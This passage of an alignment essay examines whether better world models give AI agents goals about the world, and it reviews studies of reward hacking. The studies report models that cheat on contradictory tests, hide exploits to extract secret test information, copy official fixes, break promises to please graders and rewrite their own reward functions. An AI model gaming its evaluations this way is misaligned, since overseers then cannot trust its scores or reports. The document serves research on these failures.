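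The theorem also requires $r^*$ to be independent of what is attainable. But people form many of their wants by living in the world and learning what is possible. Someone who wants a bridge already knows that steel exists and that rivers stay roughly where they are. To that extent, the designer's preferences favour outcomes that an agent could reach, and the list of alternatives can be shorter.

The crucial assumption for the dispute over better learning is that the proxy is independent of the environment given $r^*$. The designer fixes $\hat r$ before anyone learns what is attainable and cannot revise it afterwards. In the special case with a million groups, the factor of a million comes entirely from the designer not knowing which group is attainable. A designer who could find this out from the agent's learned model would need a good outcome only in that group, which would take about 2.3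 bits.

The theorem's assumptions therefore exclude the designer in the opposing view, who waits for a good world model and then uses it to state the goal. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that their theory covers only reward functions specified up front. They suggest that continually learning human preferences might avoid the danger, partly because the agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of.

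The theorem shows that it matters when the proxy is fixed. Everything the agent learns afterwards helps it exploit the proxy's errors, but the same knowledge reduces how much the designer has to specify if the designer can draw on it. This doesn't vindicate the opposing view, because specifying the 2.3 bits is easy only if the designer can find the right outcome in the model and tell that it is good, and the theorem doesn't address whether anyone can do that.

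### Do more capable models exploit their scoring more?

Marklund and colleagues concede that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system with frozen parameters, so it isn't explicitly optimising a consequentialist objective while people use it. Whether it acts as if it were is an empirical question. Most of the evidence comes from coding tasks, where a program checks a language model's work. Researchers call it reward hacking when a model gets a good score in a way that defeats the purpose of the task.

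Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, altered the tests in two standard sets of coding problems so that they contradicted the written specification. They told the models to follow the specification and to stop if the tests were flawed, so any model that passed had cheated. GPT-5, the highest-performing model in their comparison, cheated on 76 per cent of the tasks in one version of the set based on real software projects and on 54 per cent in another version. Some models made their programs return an object that counts as equal to anything the test compares it with. This is a close software counterpart of the screen, because the checker registers the right answer whatever the program has computed.

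Zhong and colleagues found that more capable models generally cheated more, though Anthropic's newer Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4 cheated less than the older Sonnet 3.7. Stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92 per cent to 1 per cent on simpler problems with contradictory tests.

A comparison of models by size in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) bears more directly on the claim about prediction. A model with 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network, hacked at a rate of 0.08. Models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, from three families, hacked at rates between 0.45 and 0.50. On a probe of how far each model had come to represent its evaluator, the small model scored 0.10 and the larger ones 0.60 to 0.65, which fits the idea that a model needs to predict its evaluator before it can exploit it. Versions trained to follow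 instructions scored even higher, but safety behaviour partly suppressed their hacking, so a higher probe score doesn't always mean more hacking. Larger models are also better at many things besides prediction, so the comparison can't show that better prediction caused the increase in hacking.

Exploits can be common enough to make a model's abilities hard to measure. In June 2026 the research organisation METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In one task the model hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to obtain information about secret tests, and in another it extracted source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure and more than 270 hours if it counts as success. Discarding the cheating attempts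 gives 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR does not consider any of these figures robust. It detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had tested with the same software set-up, though it notes that prompts and task wording can affect the rate. METR also observed that the model reasoned about the evaluation environment and showed considerable awareness of its own situation.

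Luo, Luu and colleagues (2026) give the fullest comparison across model generations in *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents*. They used language models to audit 3,810 attempts that had passed their tests. An attempt counted as a violation only if it showed a concrete exploit, evidence of intent and an actual or intended effect on the grade. The table gives the share of passed tasks with at least one violation on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software repairs.

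| Developer | Earlier model | Later model | Latest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.7: 24% of 49 tasks | Fable 5: 73% of 49 | Fable 5.1: 11% of 36 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.1: 2% of 104 tasks | GPT-5.6 Sol: 68% of 104 | GPT-6 Astra: 0% of 96 |

The rise fits the claim that more capable models find more exploits. Among the tasks that both GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol passed, only the newer model committed a violation on 70, and only the older model did on one. The fall is harder to interpret. Fable 5.1 passed fewer tasks, but this accounts for only about 7 percentage points of its drop. Luo and colleagues don't attribute the drop to better alignment, because they hadn't equalised the models' access to the internet or to the projects' version histories. METR had warned that if future models misbehaved less, they might only have learned to evade detection, but no one has shown that this explains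 the drop. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), which ran eight models on twenty tasks, concludes that recent Claude models no longer show the reward hacking that users had reported in earlier ones.

In many of the violations that Luo and colleagues found, the model looks up the official repair in the project's version history and copies it. This breaks a rule about how to do the task, but it differs from the screen because the copied repair may fix the bug, in which case the tests are right about the software. These violations are evidence that models exploit scoring, but not that they prefer false observations to real results.

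### Why capability can also reduce exploitation

Other studies find less exploitation by stronger models. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, from a parser for a data format to an operating-system kernel. The agents could see tests of individual features, while hidden tests checked whether those features worked together. Almost all the models scored nearly perfectly on the visible tests, but stronger models did better on the hidden ones, so their gap between the two scores was smaller, though the gap never reached zero. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size.

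Zhao and colleagues treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs, which is clearly an exploit. But an agent that tries to make the features work together and fails also produces a gap. Some of the improvement in stronger models may just be better programming.

Difficulty may explain part of the conflict between these results. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) tested five models on puzzles such as Wordle, at five levels of difficulty and with known ways to cheat. In most combinations of model and puzzle, the models cheated more at harder levels. Difficulty affects the bridge robot's choice in the same way, because the robot puts up the screen only if it expects a higher score from the screen than the 0.70 it expects from building honestly. A more capable robot is more confident that the screen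 will work, but it also builds better. If its honest success rate rose to 0.995, it would choose to build honestly even if the screen worked 99 per cent of the time. Greater capability can therefore make cheating more or less likely, depending on how hard the task is for that robot.

A fixed set of problems can make stronger models look better behaved than they are. Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld (2025), in *EvilGenie*, found no significant trend in reward hacking over time and a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models, but they can't rule out that the hacking has only moved to harder tasks. In a separate comparison, OpenAI's Codex agent hard-coded the expected answers on 0.7 per cent of 145 clear problems but on 44 per cent of nine flawed problems, whose tests rejected some valid solutions. Nine problems are too few to estimate a rate precisely, but the contrast suggests that models often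 cheat because their honest solutions fail the tests.

### Reward as a cause of behaviour or as its goal

A model can exploit its scoring without valuing the score. Alex Turner argued in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* that reward shapes a policy during training but doesn't automatically become the policy's goal. His argument mainly concerns methods that adjust a policy directly, without planning through a model of the world. In these methods, a reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a trainer presses a button each time a robot puts rubbish in a bin, the robot gets better at recognising rubbish and carrying it to the bin, and it can do so without ever having thought about the button.

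If the robot later learns that the button causes these changes, then on Turner's account it would judge pressing the button by its current values. It would foresee that pressing would turn it into a robot that presses buttons and leaves rubbish on the floor, so it would decline. Better prediction would protect its goal, much as it did for the robot that valued the bridge itself. Turner agrees that AIXI would seize control of its reward, because its designer defined it to pursue reward, but he denies that trained systems approach AIXI in the limit. If he is right, the delusion-box results and Cohen's argument apply to a type of agent that ordinary training need not produce.

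Turner's test for a reward optimiser is whether it reliably chooses reward without the task over the task without reward. Few experiments offer that choice, but *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Carson Denison and colleagues that comes close. They trained language models on a series of increasingly exploitable tasks, then gave them access to their own reward function. Some models rewrote the function without being trained to, but in fewer than 1 per cent of trials. Retraining and harmlessness training didn't eliminate the behaviour. According to the review, the overall evidence on reward hacking is a consistent but weak positive signal, and it is uncertain whether models would act this way in natural conditions.

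Turner's account also had a gap, which he acknowledged in 2025. He had assumed that an agent would rarely think about reward early in training, so there would be few such thoughts to strengthen. But a language model has already read about reward, graders and reinforcement learning before its own reinforcement learning begins. If it thinks about what the grader will reward and then earns a reward, training can strengthen that kind of thought.

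In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model follows its grader or its developers. Both kinds of model behave the same way whenever the grader rewards what the developers want, so the experimenters set the two in conflict. They trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty. In the other copy's documents, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise.

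The experimenters applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. A late version broke its promise 87 per cent of the time when it believed that the grader rewarded completion, and 9 per cent when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40 and 24 per cent. Further training therefore made the model's behaviour depend much more on its beliefs about the grader. This is stronger evidence than any count of exploits, because the experimenters changed the model's belief and its behaviour changed as a result. However, the evidence covers only coding tasks, and the experimenters can't rule out an effect from some other difference between the sets of documents.

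Even so, the experiment doesn't settle what the model values. A model that treats the grader's approval as an end in itself would break the promise, and so would one that seeks approval to avoid modification and protect some other goal. Højmark and colleagues deliberately don't separate these cases, since both models follow the grader as long as oversight is present. The result also doesn't show that the objective is observation-level. "Make the grader approve" could refer to a number the model expects to receive, or to a fact about a program running on another machine. A forged approval would satisfy the first objective but not the second. The promise-breaking task offers no way to forge approval, so a model with either objective would behave the same way in it.

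## Why does perfect prediction not supply a goal about the world?

Learning more about rivers, steel and people may not make the robot value the bridge itself, as its designer wants, even though a complete picture of the world would seem to include what its builders want. The observations may not settle whether the valued fact is true, the rewards may be false, people's behaviour may be consistent with many different wishes, and the best available predictor may contain no description of the world's true state.

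### When no observation settles the question

Kosoy gives an example with three states, two actions and one possible observation. The starting state is worth 0.5, a good state is worth 1 and a bad state is worth 0. On one hypothesis, the action $a_+$ always leads to the good state and $a_-$ to the bad one. The other hypothesis swaps the two actions' effects. The agent knows what each state is worth, but it receives the same blank observation whatever it does.

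In this world, an agent that always expects a blank is right under every policy, so it is a perfect learner even in the stronger sense. But the agent should act in opposite ways under the two hypotheses, and no experiment can show it which one is true. Each action has the same effect from every state, so the problem isn't an early mistake that the agent can't undo.

Suppose the agent gives each hypothesis a probability of 0.5 and chooses $a_+$ in a fraction $f$ of the rounds. Once it has left the starting state, it averages $f$ per round if $a_+$ is the good action and $1-f$ if $a_-$ is, so it expects 0.5 per round whatever $f$ is. An agent that knew the truth would get 1 per round. Regret therefore grows by 0.5 every round, without limit. If each round counts for $\gamma$ times as much as the one before, the expected totals are

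$$\text{uninformed: } \frac{1}{2(1-\gamma)} \qquad\qquad \text{informed: } \frac{1}{2}+\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, the uninformed agent expects 50 and the informed one 99.5.

Translating the goal into the observation-level objective $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h]$ hides this loss. The translated objective averages over both hypotheses, so it gives 0.5 after every history, even for an agent that knows which action is good. The informed agent therefore scores no better than the uninformed one, and the regret is zero. A designer who looked only at this regret would conclude that the agent had nothing left to learn.

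*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* also objects to the translation because agents with different sensors have different histories, and there is no natural joint prior over all of them. If a person and a robot both want the bridge, their translated objectives are functions of different histories, and the theory cannot express that they want the same thing.

Kosoy attributes the problem to the reward in the example being entirely unobservable, which is worse than being imperceptible. The woman in Dominica who pays to save a life in Africa doesn't see the result, but somebody could go and check. Kosoy compares the agent in the example to a donor who cares about a Flying Spaghetti Monster whose existence makes no difference to anything. Kosoy proposes admitting only goals that some experiment could estimate, called instrumental reward functions. This excludes the example, but also some goals that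 people might sincerely hold, such as a wish about galaxies too distant for any signal from them to reach us.

A designer can also reduce the loss by supplying a better prior. If the designer has good reason to give $a_+$ a 0.9 chance of being the good action, an agent that always chooses it expects 0.9 per round. But that information comes from the designer, and the agent can never improve on it from its observations.

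Most practical cases are less extreme. Parisi, Mohammedalamen and colleagues (2024) study agents that see their reward only some of the time, for instance after asking a human to supervise them or switching on a monitoring system. Mohammedalamen and Bowling (2026), in *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)*, extend this work to environments where the agent must generalise from monitored states to unmonitored ones. Such an agent can learn to pursue something it rarely sees if the unmonitored states resemble the monitored ones in relevant ways. A theory of partial monitoring already classifies how quickly regret can fall in environments without changing states. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* lists extending this theory to environments with states as a research direction, and notes that ruling out irreversible mistakes isn't enough to make hidden rewards learnable.

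### When the rewards are false

Many agents do receive a reward in every state, so perhaps they could learn the objective from that. Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, examine what happens when some of the rewards are wrong. In their model, each state $s$ has a true reward $\dot R(s)$ between 0 and 1. A corruption function $C_s$ turns it into the reward that the agent observes:

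$$\hat R(s) = C_s(\dot R(s))$$

"Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel" gives the example of a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it maximum reward. The robot can learn the layout of the house and predict every reward exactly without knowing whether standing in the shower is worth anything.

Their no-free-lunch theorem assumes that any true reward function can occur with any corruption function. Every world then has a counterpart in which the true reward of each state is $1-\dot R(s)$ and the corruption differs so that the observed rewards are the same. The agent can't tell the two worlds apart, so it behaves identically in both. If it earns a total true reward of $G$ over $t$ steps in one world, it earns $t-G$ in the other.

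Let $M$ be the most a policy could earn in the first world and $m$ the least. The most a policy could earn in the mirror world is then $t-m$. The agent's regret is $M-G$ in the first world and $(t-m)-(t-G)=G-m$ in the mirror world. These add up to $M-m$, so at least one is half of $M-m$ or more. Applying this to the world where $M-m$ is largest proves the theorem that no policy can have a worst-case regret below half the worst possible regret. If the house robot leaves the shower to bake cakes, it may be in the world where the reward for cakes was false and the reward for showering was true.

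Everitt and colleagues don't find this surprising, because unlimited corruption removes any connection between observed and true rewards. For their next result, which is harder to dismiss, they assume that designers have secured some states against corruption, that only a limited number of the others are corrupt, that high rewards are common, and that the agent can reach any state and stay there. They consider one agent that maximises the observed reward and another that treats the observed reward as evidence and maximises the expected true reward. The second agent is in effect pursuing $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h]$.

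Both agents can do almost as badly as possible. With $n$ unsecured states, their regret per step can approach $1-1/n$, which is 0.9 for ten states. After exploring, each agent settles in the state it prefers given the evidence. Even if only two states are corrupt, that state can be nearly worthless while the state with the lowest observed reward is the best.

This is a worst case, and the set of worlds was chosen to produce it. An agent that maximises expected true reward still does best on average according to its own prior. But the result shows that the staged video received no credit under $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h]$ only because the bridge robot already knew what a screen does. The same objective gives much less protection to an agent that doesn't know where its evidence is unreliable.

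Everitt and colleagues attribute part of the problem to how ordinary reinforcement learning delivers feedback. The agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state, so it never receives evidence against a falsely high reward. In what they call decoupled reinforcement learning, the agent can receive an evaluation of one state while in another. The evaluation might come from a supervisor who carefully assesses a situation, from a story about events elsewhere, or from watching an expert choose where to go.

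They show the effect with two states, of which at most one is corrupt. Suppose an agent is told in both states that the first is worth 0 and the second is worth 1. It can conclude that these values are correct, since both states would otherwise have to be corrupt. An ordinary agent sees a 0 in the first state and a 1 in the second. It can rule out only that the first is worth 1 and the second 0, so both might still be worth 0, or both 1.

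More generally, let $q$ be the largest possible number of corrupt states. If the agent can receive evaluations of each state from a secured state, or from more than $2q$ different states, it can learn the whole true reward function in a finite expected time. With more than $2q$ sources, a majority vote is always right. If the agent then maximises expected true reward, its average regret falls to zero. The bridge robot, for example, could get its outside evaluation of the riverbank from an inspector's report that it reads at its depot. A screen in front of the camera on the riverbank doesn't change the report.

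Under these conditions, learning supplies the true reward function, so it can help to supply a world-level objective. But the designers have to provide the outside evaluations and a correct limit on the errors. They also have to build an agent that maximises the true reward, because one that maximises the observed reward could learn the true function and ignore it.

The limit on errors suits a broken sensor, which fails in particular places, but not an inspector who always mistakes painted plywood for steel. His reports contain the same error wherever the robot reads them, so a majority vote would confirm it. Everitt and colleagues accept that irrational or mistaken humans probably need a different analysis. They also consider quantilisation, which makes the agent choose partly at random instead of always taking the option that looks best. This can limit the damage when good states greatly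 outnumber corrupt ones, but it doesn't reveal which states are corrupt.

### When behaviour fits many different wishes

Instead of relying on rewards, an agent could infer what people want from what they do, an approach called inverse reinforcement learning. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) assumes that such an agent knows the environment perfectly and also knows the person's policy $\dot\pi$, meaning what the person would do in every state. The agent can already predict every action, so it has nothing more to learn by watching.

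A system that perfectly predicts a person's behaviour still has to explain the person's policy, $\dot\pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair $(p, R)$. The reward function $R$ represents what the person wants, and the planner $p$ turns those wants into behaviour and contains all the person's skills and biases. A pair fits the person if $p(R)=\dot\pi$. Their first theorem is that every reward function belongs to some pair that fits. The proof pairs each reward function with a planner that produces $\dot\pi$ whatever $R$ is.

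Consider a driver who takes a slow road over an old bridge to work every morning. At least four explanations fit everything she does:

- She wants to arrive early, but she misjudges the traffic.
- She wants nothing, and her planner produces the same journey regardless.
- She wants to make exactly these turns, and she is perfectly rational.
- She wants to avoid exactly these turns, and she always does the opposite of what she wants.

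An agent that tried to help her would show her a faster route on the first explanation, leave her alone on the second, keep the old bridge open on the third and perhaps close it on the fourth. No prediction about her driving can decide between them. In Bayesian terms, the probability of her behaviour given her wants is

$$P(\dot\pi \mid R) = \sum_{p} P(\dot\pi \mid R, p)\,P(p),$$

which has no value until somebody supplies a prior $P(p)$ over planners. Armstrong and Mindermann also treat behaviour as a corrupted signal of what a person wants and apply the no-free-lunch theorem. An agent that assumes nothing about the planner then can't guarantee less than half of the worst possible regret.

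Preferring the simplest explanation gives little reason to reject the others. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair of wants and planner by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Adding a little code to the program for the simplest pair that fits the driver computes her policy, and a few more lines turn that policy into any of the last three explanations on the list. Those explanations therefore can't be much more complex than the simplest one. Reversing the sign of both the wants and the planner also takes very little code, so "she wants to arrive early and plans fairly well" is about as simple as "she wants to arrive late and plans to achieve the opposite".

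Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is more complex than the absurd ones. It would have to specify the exact size of every human bias and explain, for example, why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. It would also have to settle what counts as a mistake, which people in different cultures judge differently. These arguments are informal, and all the results depend on a reasonable choice of programming language, since a contrived language could abbreviate the right answer to a single symbol. The result about reversed signs doesn't need the conjecture, because even if the sensible explanation were the simplest, its opposite would be only slightly more complex.

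People nevertheless interpret one another's wishes every day, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions that don't come from observation about what others want and how rationally they act. Armstrong and Mindermann call these "normative assumptions" and regard their result as an instance of David Hume's claim that no description of what is the case implies what ought to be.

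Kosoy argues for the contrary view in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, which proposes a measure of how far a policy should count as an agent. The measure is based on how well the policy pursues some utility function, minus a penalty for that function's complexity. A function that rewards the driver for exactly the turns she makes has to contain her whole policy, so the penalty typically cancels whatever the function explains. Armstrong and Mindermann's measure doesn't penalise such a function, because it adds up the complexity of the whole explanation, and every explanation has to contain the policy in some form. On Kosoy's measure, the functions that score highest are the best candidates for what the driver wants.

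The proposal also eliminates the reversed explanation, since it considers only utility functions that the policy pursues well. But this requires assuming that people tend to get what they want, which is a normative assumption in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense. The two positions are therefore similar in that both need something besides the observed behaviour. Kosoy adds a general rule that a designer could write down once, without listing anybody's values. The overview defends this rule by arguing that calling an AI system "aligned" already presupposes people with more or less well-defined values. Similarly, astronomers speak of the sun's centre of mass although nobody can say exactly which particles belong to the sun.

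It isn't yet clear that the rule works. Kosoy conjectured that two utility functions that share an ideal AIXI policy must be equivalent in a certain local sense. A later note in the overview marks the conjecture as false as stated, though other versions may hold. A commenter on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* suspects that some highly capable agents would score low, because a program that explicitly searches for the best action can be very short.

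The proposal's most serious limitation is that it offers the least assurance for ordinary people, who make the systematic mistakes that Armstrong and Mindermann's problem is about. According to the overview, inference is likely to be accurate only as a policy approaches ideal agency. A person at that limit already acts optimally and needs no help, while for anyone else, errors in the inferred wants might cancel the benefit of pursuing those wants more competently.

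### When the best predictor omits the true state

Suppose that a designer does know what to value and can write it as a function of the whole world. Alex Mennen proposed a variant of AIXI that accepts such a function. AIXI already treats the world as a program $q$ that turns actions into observations, so Mennen removed the rewards and defined utility on the program itself, together with the agent's actions. The agent chooses

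$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k} \dots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m} \; \sum_{q:\, q(a_1 \dots a_m) = o_1 \dots o_m} U(q,\, a_1 \dots a_m)\, 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

In the original formula, the total reward is outside the sum over programs, so it is the same for every program that produces a given history. Here $U$ is inside the sum, so two programs with the same output can have different utilities. A program that simulates a river and a screen has internal states that never appear in its output, and $U$ can depend on whether those states include a bridge across the river. If there is no bridge, the staged video adds no utility.

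Writing a $U$ that recognises a bridge inside any possible program would be extremely hard. But if a designer had one, and the world were one of the programs in the sum, the variant would do what the designer wanted as far as the evidence allowed. No evidence could change the relative weights of programs that predict the same observations for every course of action, like the two hypotheses in Kosoy's example.

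The main objection applies when none of the programs in AIXI's mixture reproduces the world, for example because the world is at least as complex as AIXI itself. AIXI still predicts well in this case, but no program contains the true state of the world, so the agent never evaluates $U$ on that state. It evaluates $U$ on approximations weighted by how well they predict observations, and these are not guaranteed to be good for calculating utility.

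Take a bridge robot with limited memory and two models of the river. The first treats the bridge as a solid slab and has an excellent account of light and weather. The second represents every girder correctly but handles light crudely. Neither is the true environment, and the robot has no room for a model that does both jobs well. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the slab model gives each day's actual frame a probability of 0.90 and the girder model gives it 0.80. After 100 days, Bayes' rule has multiplied the odds in favour of the slab model by

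$$\left(\frac{0.90}{0.80}\right)^{100} \approx 130{,}000.$$

Suppose a girder inside the bridge has cracked and only the girder model represents the crack. A robot that scores the frames loses no predictive accuracy, because it now relies on the model that predicts frames best. A robot that values a sound bridge takes its estimate of $U$ almost entirely from that same model, which has no girders in it. It may keep believing that $U$ is 1 when the true value is 0, and each new frame makes it more confident in the wrong model.

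Theorists can bound a Bayesian mixture's loss in predictive accuracy, but there is no corresponding bound for $U$, where the error can be as large as the function's whole range and last forever. An agent with an observation-level objective still faces difficulties because it has to choose actions as well as predict. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* describes a rich theory of prediction for the non-realizable case and says that reinforcement learning is much less understood there. An agent with a world-level objective faces the same difficulty, in addition to the error in $U$.

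This matters for any physical agent, because its hypotheses are unlikely to include the real world. How much harm results depends on the goal. Engineers treat steel as continuous although it consists of atoms, and they still judge correctly whether a bridge will stand. If every approximation that predicts well also agrees on whether the bridge will stand, $U$ is nearly right even though no hypothesis is true. Mennen's variant would need a condition like this. Whether it holds for the concepts that people and machines use is partly an empirical question.

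### Missing facts and missing objectives

We can sort these cases by imagining that we give the agent a true statement and it fully believes it. In Kosoy's example, telling the agent that "$a_+$ leads to the good state" would raise its expected reward from 0.5 to 1 per round. The agent already had the right objective but lacked a single bit of information that no learner could have obtained from its observations.

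A robot that maximises expected true reward would likewise leave the shower once it learned that its sensor fails there. Decoupled feedback can sometimes reveal this fault, so a learner could discover it from better data. An agent built to serve the driver would also benefit from being told that she wants to arrive early. But knowing this adds nothing to its predictions of what she will do, so even a perfect predictor of her behaviour can't infer it without assuming something about how her behaviour relates to her wants.

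The robot with only a slab model couldn't use the statement that a girder has cracked, because none of its hypotheses includes a girder. It needs hypotheses that include girders before the statement can affect its estimate of $U$.

Unlike all of these, the bridge robot behind its screen can't be corrected by more learning, because it isn't mistaken about anything. Telling it that the river is empty would change nothing, since a perfect learner can already predict what its camera would show without the screen, and its objective depends only on the frames. Its designers would have to change the objective so that it refers to the bridge, which the robot's model may already represent.

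## Can a goal be stated inside a learned world model?

Designers who want the robot to value the bridge could let it learn about rivers and steel first, and attach the goal to the result. Bill Hibbard proposed this in a 2012 paper, *Model-based Utility Functions*. An agent of this kind works out its utility in two steps. It infers a model of the environment from its history, and then it computes utility as a function of the model's states. If the model $\nu$ has hidden states $z$, the score of a history is

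$$u(h) = \sum_z \nu(z \mid h)\,U(z)$$

This has the same form as $\mathbb{E}[U \mid h]$, but the states and their probabilities come from learning. The designer only has to write $U(z)$, a rule that gives 1 to model states with a sound bridge in them and 0 to the rest. If that rule is easy to write once the model exists, the opposing view is right, and better prediction provides most of what is needed to specify a goal about the world.

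### Utility defined on the model's states

A robot with this utility has no use for the screen, because $U$ depends only on the river. Hibbard (2013), in *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions*, calls this the natural way to avoid wireheading and points to examples in the earlier paper of agents that do not choose to delude themselves. As another example, he writes that he doesn't become a methamphetamine addict because he now values his health and his wife, and his model of the world predicts that addiction would stop him from valuing them.

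The 2012 paper reaches a similar conclusion about agents that can rewrite their own utility functions: under some standard assumptions, they will not choose to. Suppose the robot considers replacing $U$ with an easier function $U'$. Afterwards it would follow a policy $\pi'$ that suits $U'$. But it judges the change by its present $U$, and

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi'}[U] \;\le\; \max_{\pi}\, \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U],$$

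so the change can't raise its expected utility. For this argument to work, the robot has to judge its future by its present utility and correctly predict how it would behave after the change. It must also be able to follow the best policy without changing, and nobody may pay it for the change itself. A robot that applies its present classifier to the predicted frames refuses to rewrite the classifier for the same reason, so the learned model adds only the refusal of the screen. An agent that keeps its utility function in this way will also keep a mistaken one.

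Stating a goal inside a learned world model mainly requires the model to be accurate. Hibbard notes that agents with inaccurate models will fail in much simpler ways than wireheading. For example, if he mistook a pistol on the table for a hair dryer, he might shoot himself in the head while trying to dry his hair. Better prediction therefore helps an agent with such a goal.

But no real model is perfectly accurate, and a planner that compares many plans is likely to pick one that the model overrates. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) calls a model exploitable if it ranks one policy strictly above another when the true environment ranks them in the opposite order. The paper proves that this is essentially unavoidable when the agent has a large set of policies. It also derives a safe horizon within which an agent can avoid exploitation in a more relaxed sense.

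Long plans are riskier because prediction errors accumulate. For illustration, suppose a model predicts each step correctly with probability 0.99 and its errors are independent. It predicts every step of a 10-step plan correctly with probability 0.90, but every step of a 200-step plan with probability only 0.13. Raising the accuracy per step to 0.999 raises the probability for the 200-step plan to 0.82. Better learning would therefore let the robot plan further ahead before prediction errors made its plans unreliable.

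### Finding the bridge among the model's variables

The rule $U(z)$ has to identify the bridge among the variables the learner has come up with. In the 2012 proposal, the designer writes a specification in advance, and an algorithm matches it to structures in the learned model. The paper assumes this algorithm exists but doesn't provide one. For the bridge robot, the specification might describe a rigid object that touches both banks and can carry a lorry, but the model may consist of a million unnamed numbers, none of which has to represent rigidity.

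A forum post, *Half-baked idea*, tries to state a goal inside a learned world model. In its example, an AI watches a room full of animals through a camera and should care about the animals themselves. The designer lists properties of the animals in the video, such as their sizes, relative speeds and continuous movement, and the AI searches for a model that contains objects with those properties. The shapes on the camera's screen also have these properties, so the post proposes choosing the model with the most such objects, since the world contains many that the camera never shows. The post acknowledges that this needs a limit on complexity, because otherwise the AI could add any number of objects to its model. One reader replied that the AI might still assign the properties to cells, atoms or quantum fields. Another recommended *Model-based Utility Functions*, and the post's author asked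 whether that paper's section on learned models ignored the main problem.

Everitt and colleagues study the same idea under the name "belief-based rewards". A belief state is the agent's summary of its history, containing whatever the agent uses to predict. A belief-based reward function takes this summary as its input, and observations serve only to keep the agent's beliefs in line with reality. This makes tasks easier to specify, but a function of the history can capture all the same tasks, because a belief state can't contain more information than the history it summarises.

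A reward function can specify the right behavior without being useful to the designer. In one example, an agent on a grid should bring a diamond to a goal area, but it can also add fake diamonds to its view, like pictures taped to its camera lens. A history-based reward function can prevent this by rewarding the agent only if it moves one step up, then to the right, and then stops. But a designer who knew the right moves could program them directly. Basing the reward on the agent's belief state is more useful because the agent has already worked out where the diamond probably is.

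The reward function still has to decode the belief state correctly, or the agent may earn reward by entering belief states that the function decodes wrongly. The encoding can also change as the model learns. One model might represent 90 per cent confidence that a bridge is sound as (0.9, 0.1), and its successor might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A fixed reward function would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although nothing in the world had changed. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent changes to its model. Everitt and colleagues show how to remove that motive by making the agent plan as if it would always use its present model, but someone still has to adapt the reward function to the new encoding.

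Training may be able to encourage transparent beliefs. *Textual Belief States for World Models* (2026) describes a system that writes its hidden state as a list of facts and has to use that list to predict the next observation. Training rewards accurate predictions and lists whose facts are needed to make them. A designer could search such a list for "the bridge stands" much more easily than a million unnamed numbers. But including a fact about a crack that never affects any observation would lower the reward, so training would push the system to leave it out.

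### Teaching the goal by example

Designers who can't write a specification may still recognise a bridge when they see one. In what *Stable Pointers to Value II* calls model-utility learning, the robot learns its world model only by trying to predict well. Separately, it learns a classifier from labelled examples of bridge-building and of other things. The classifier takes the model's state as input instead of the frames.

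Suppose the robot finds a trick that no training example covered, such as feeding old footage into the camera's cable. A classifier that only classifies frames would accept the plan, but one that has learned to detect steel across the river in the model's state would reject it because the plan doesn't involve building a bridge. If the model's encoding changes, the designers can retrain the classifier on the original examples without knowing what the new variables mean.

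Demski then raises an objection that he considers serious. The state of a good world model includes the river, the people who labelled the examples, and the files that hold their answers. The classifier could therefore learn that a positive example is a situation that somebody recorded for this robot's training and labelled "bridge". This hypothesis fits every label by construction, whereas "a bridge spans the river" fails on every example that a labeller got wrong.

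Suppose, as an invented example, that labellers get 1 per cent of 10,000 examples wrong, and that the learner halves a hypothesis's weight for every extra bit of description, as AIXI does. The intended hypothesis needs about 0.08 bits per example, or about 800 bits, to account for the errors. The learner therefore favours it only if the hypothesis about labels takes at least 800 bits more to describe. With 20,000 examples, the difference would have to be about 1,600 bits, so collecting more labels with the same error rate puts the intended hypothesis at a greater disadvantage. If the labellers make no mistakes, the labels favour neither hypothesis, and the learner chooses whichever is simpler to describe.

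One reader of the post asked whether this was like overfitting, as when an AI that learned the piano in a green room concludes that playing requires a green room. Designers can correct that mistake by adding an example in a blue room. To correct the hypothesis about labels, they would need an example of a bridge that nobody had labelled, but they can't add one to the training set without labelling it.

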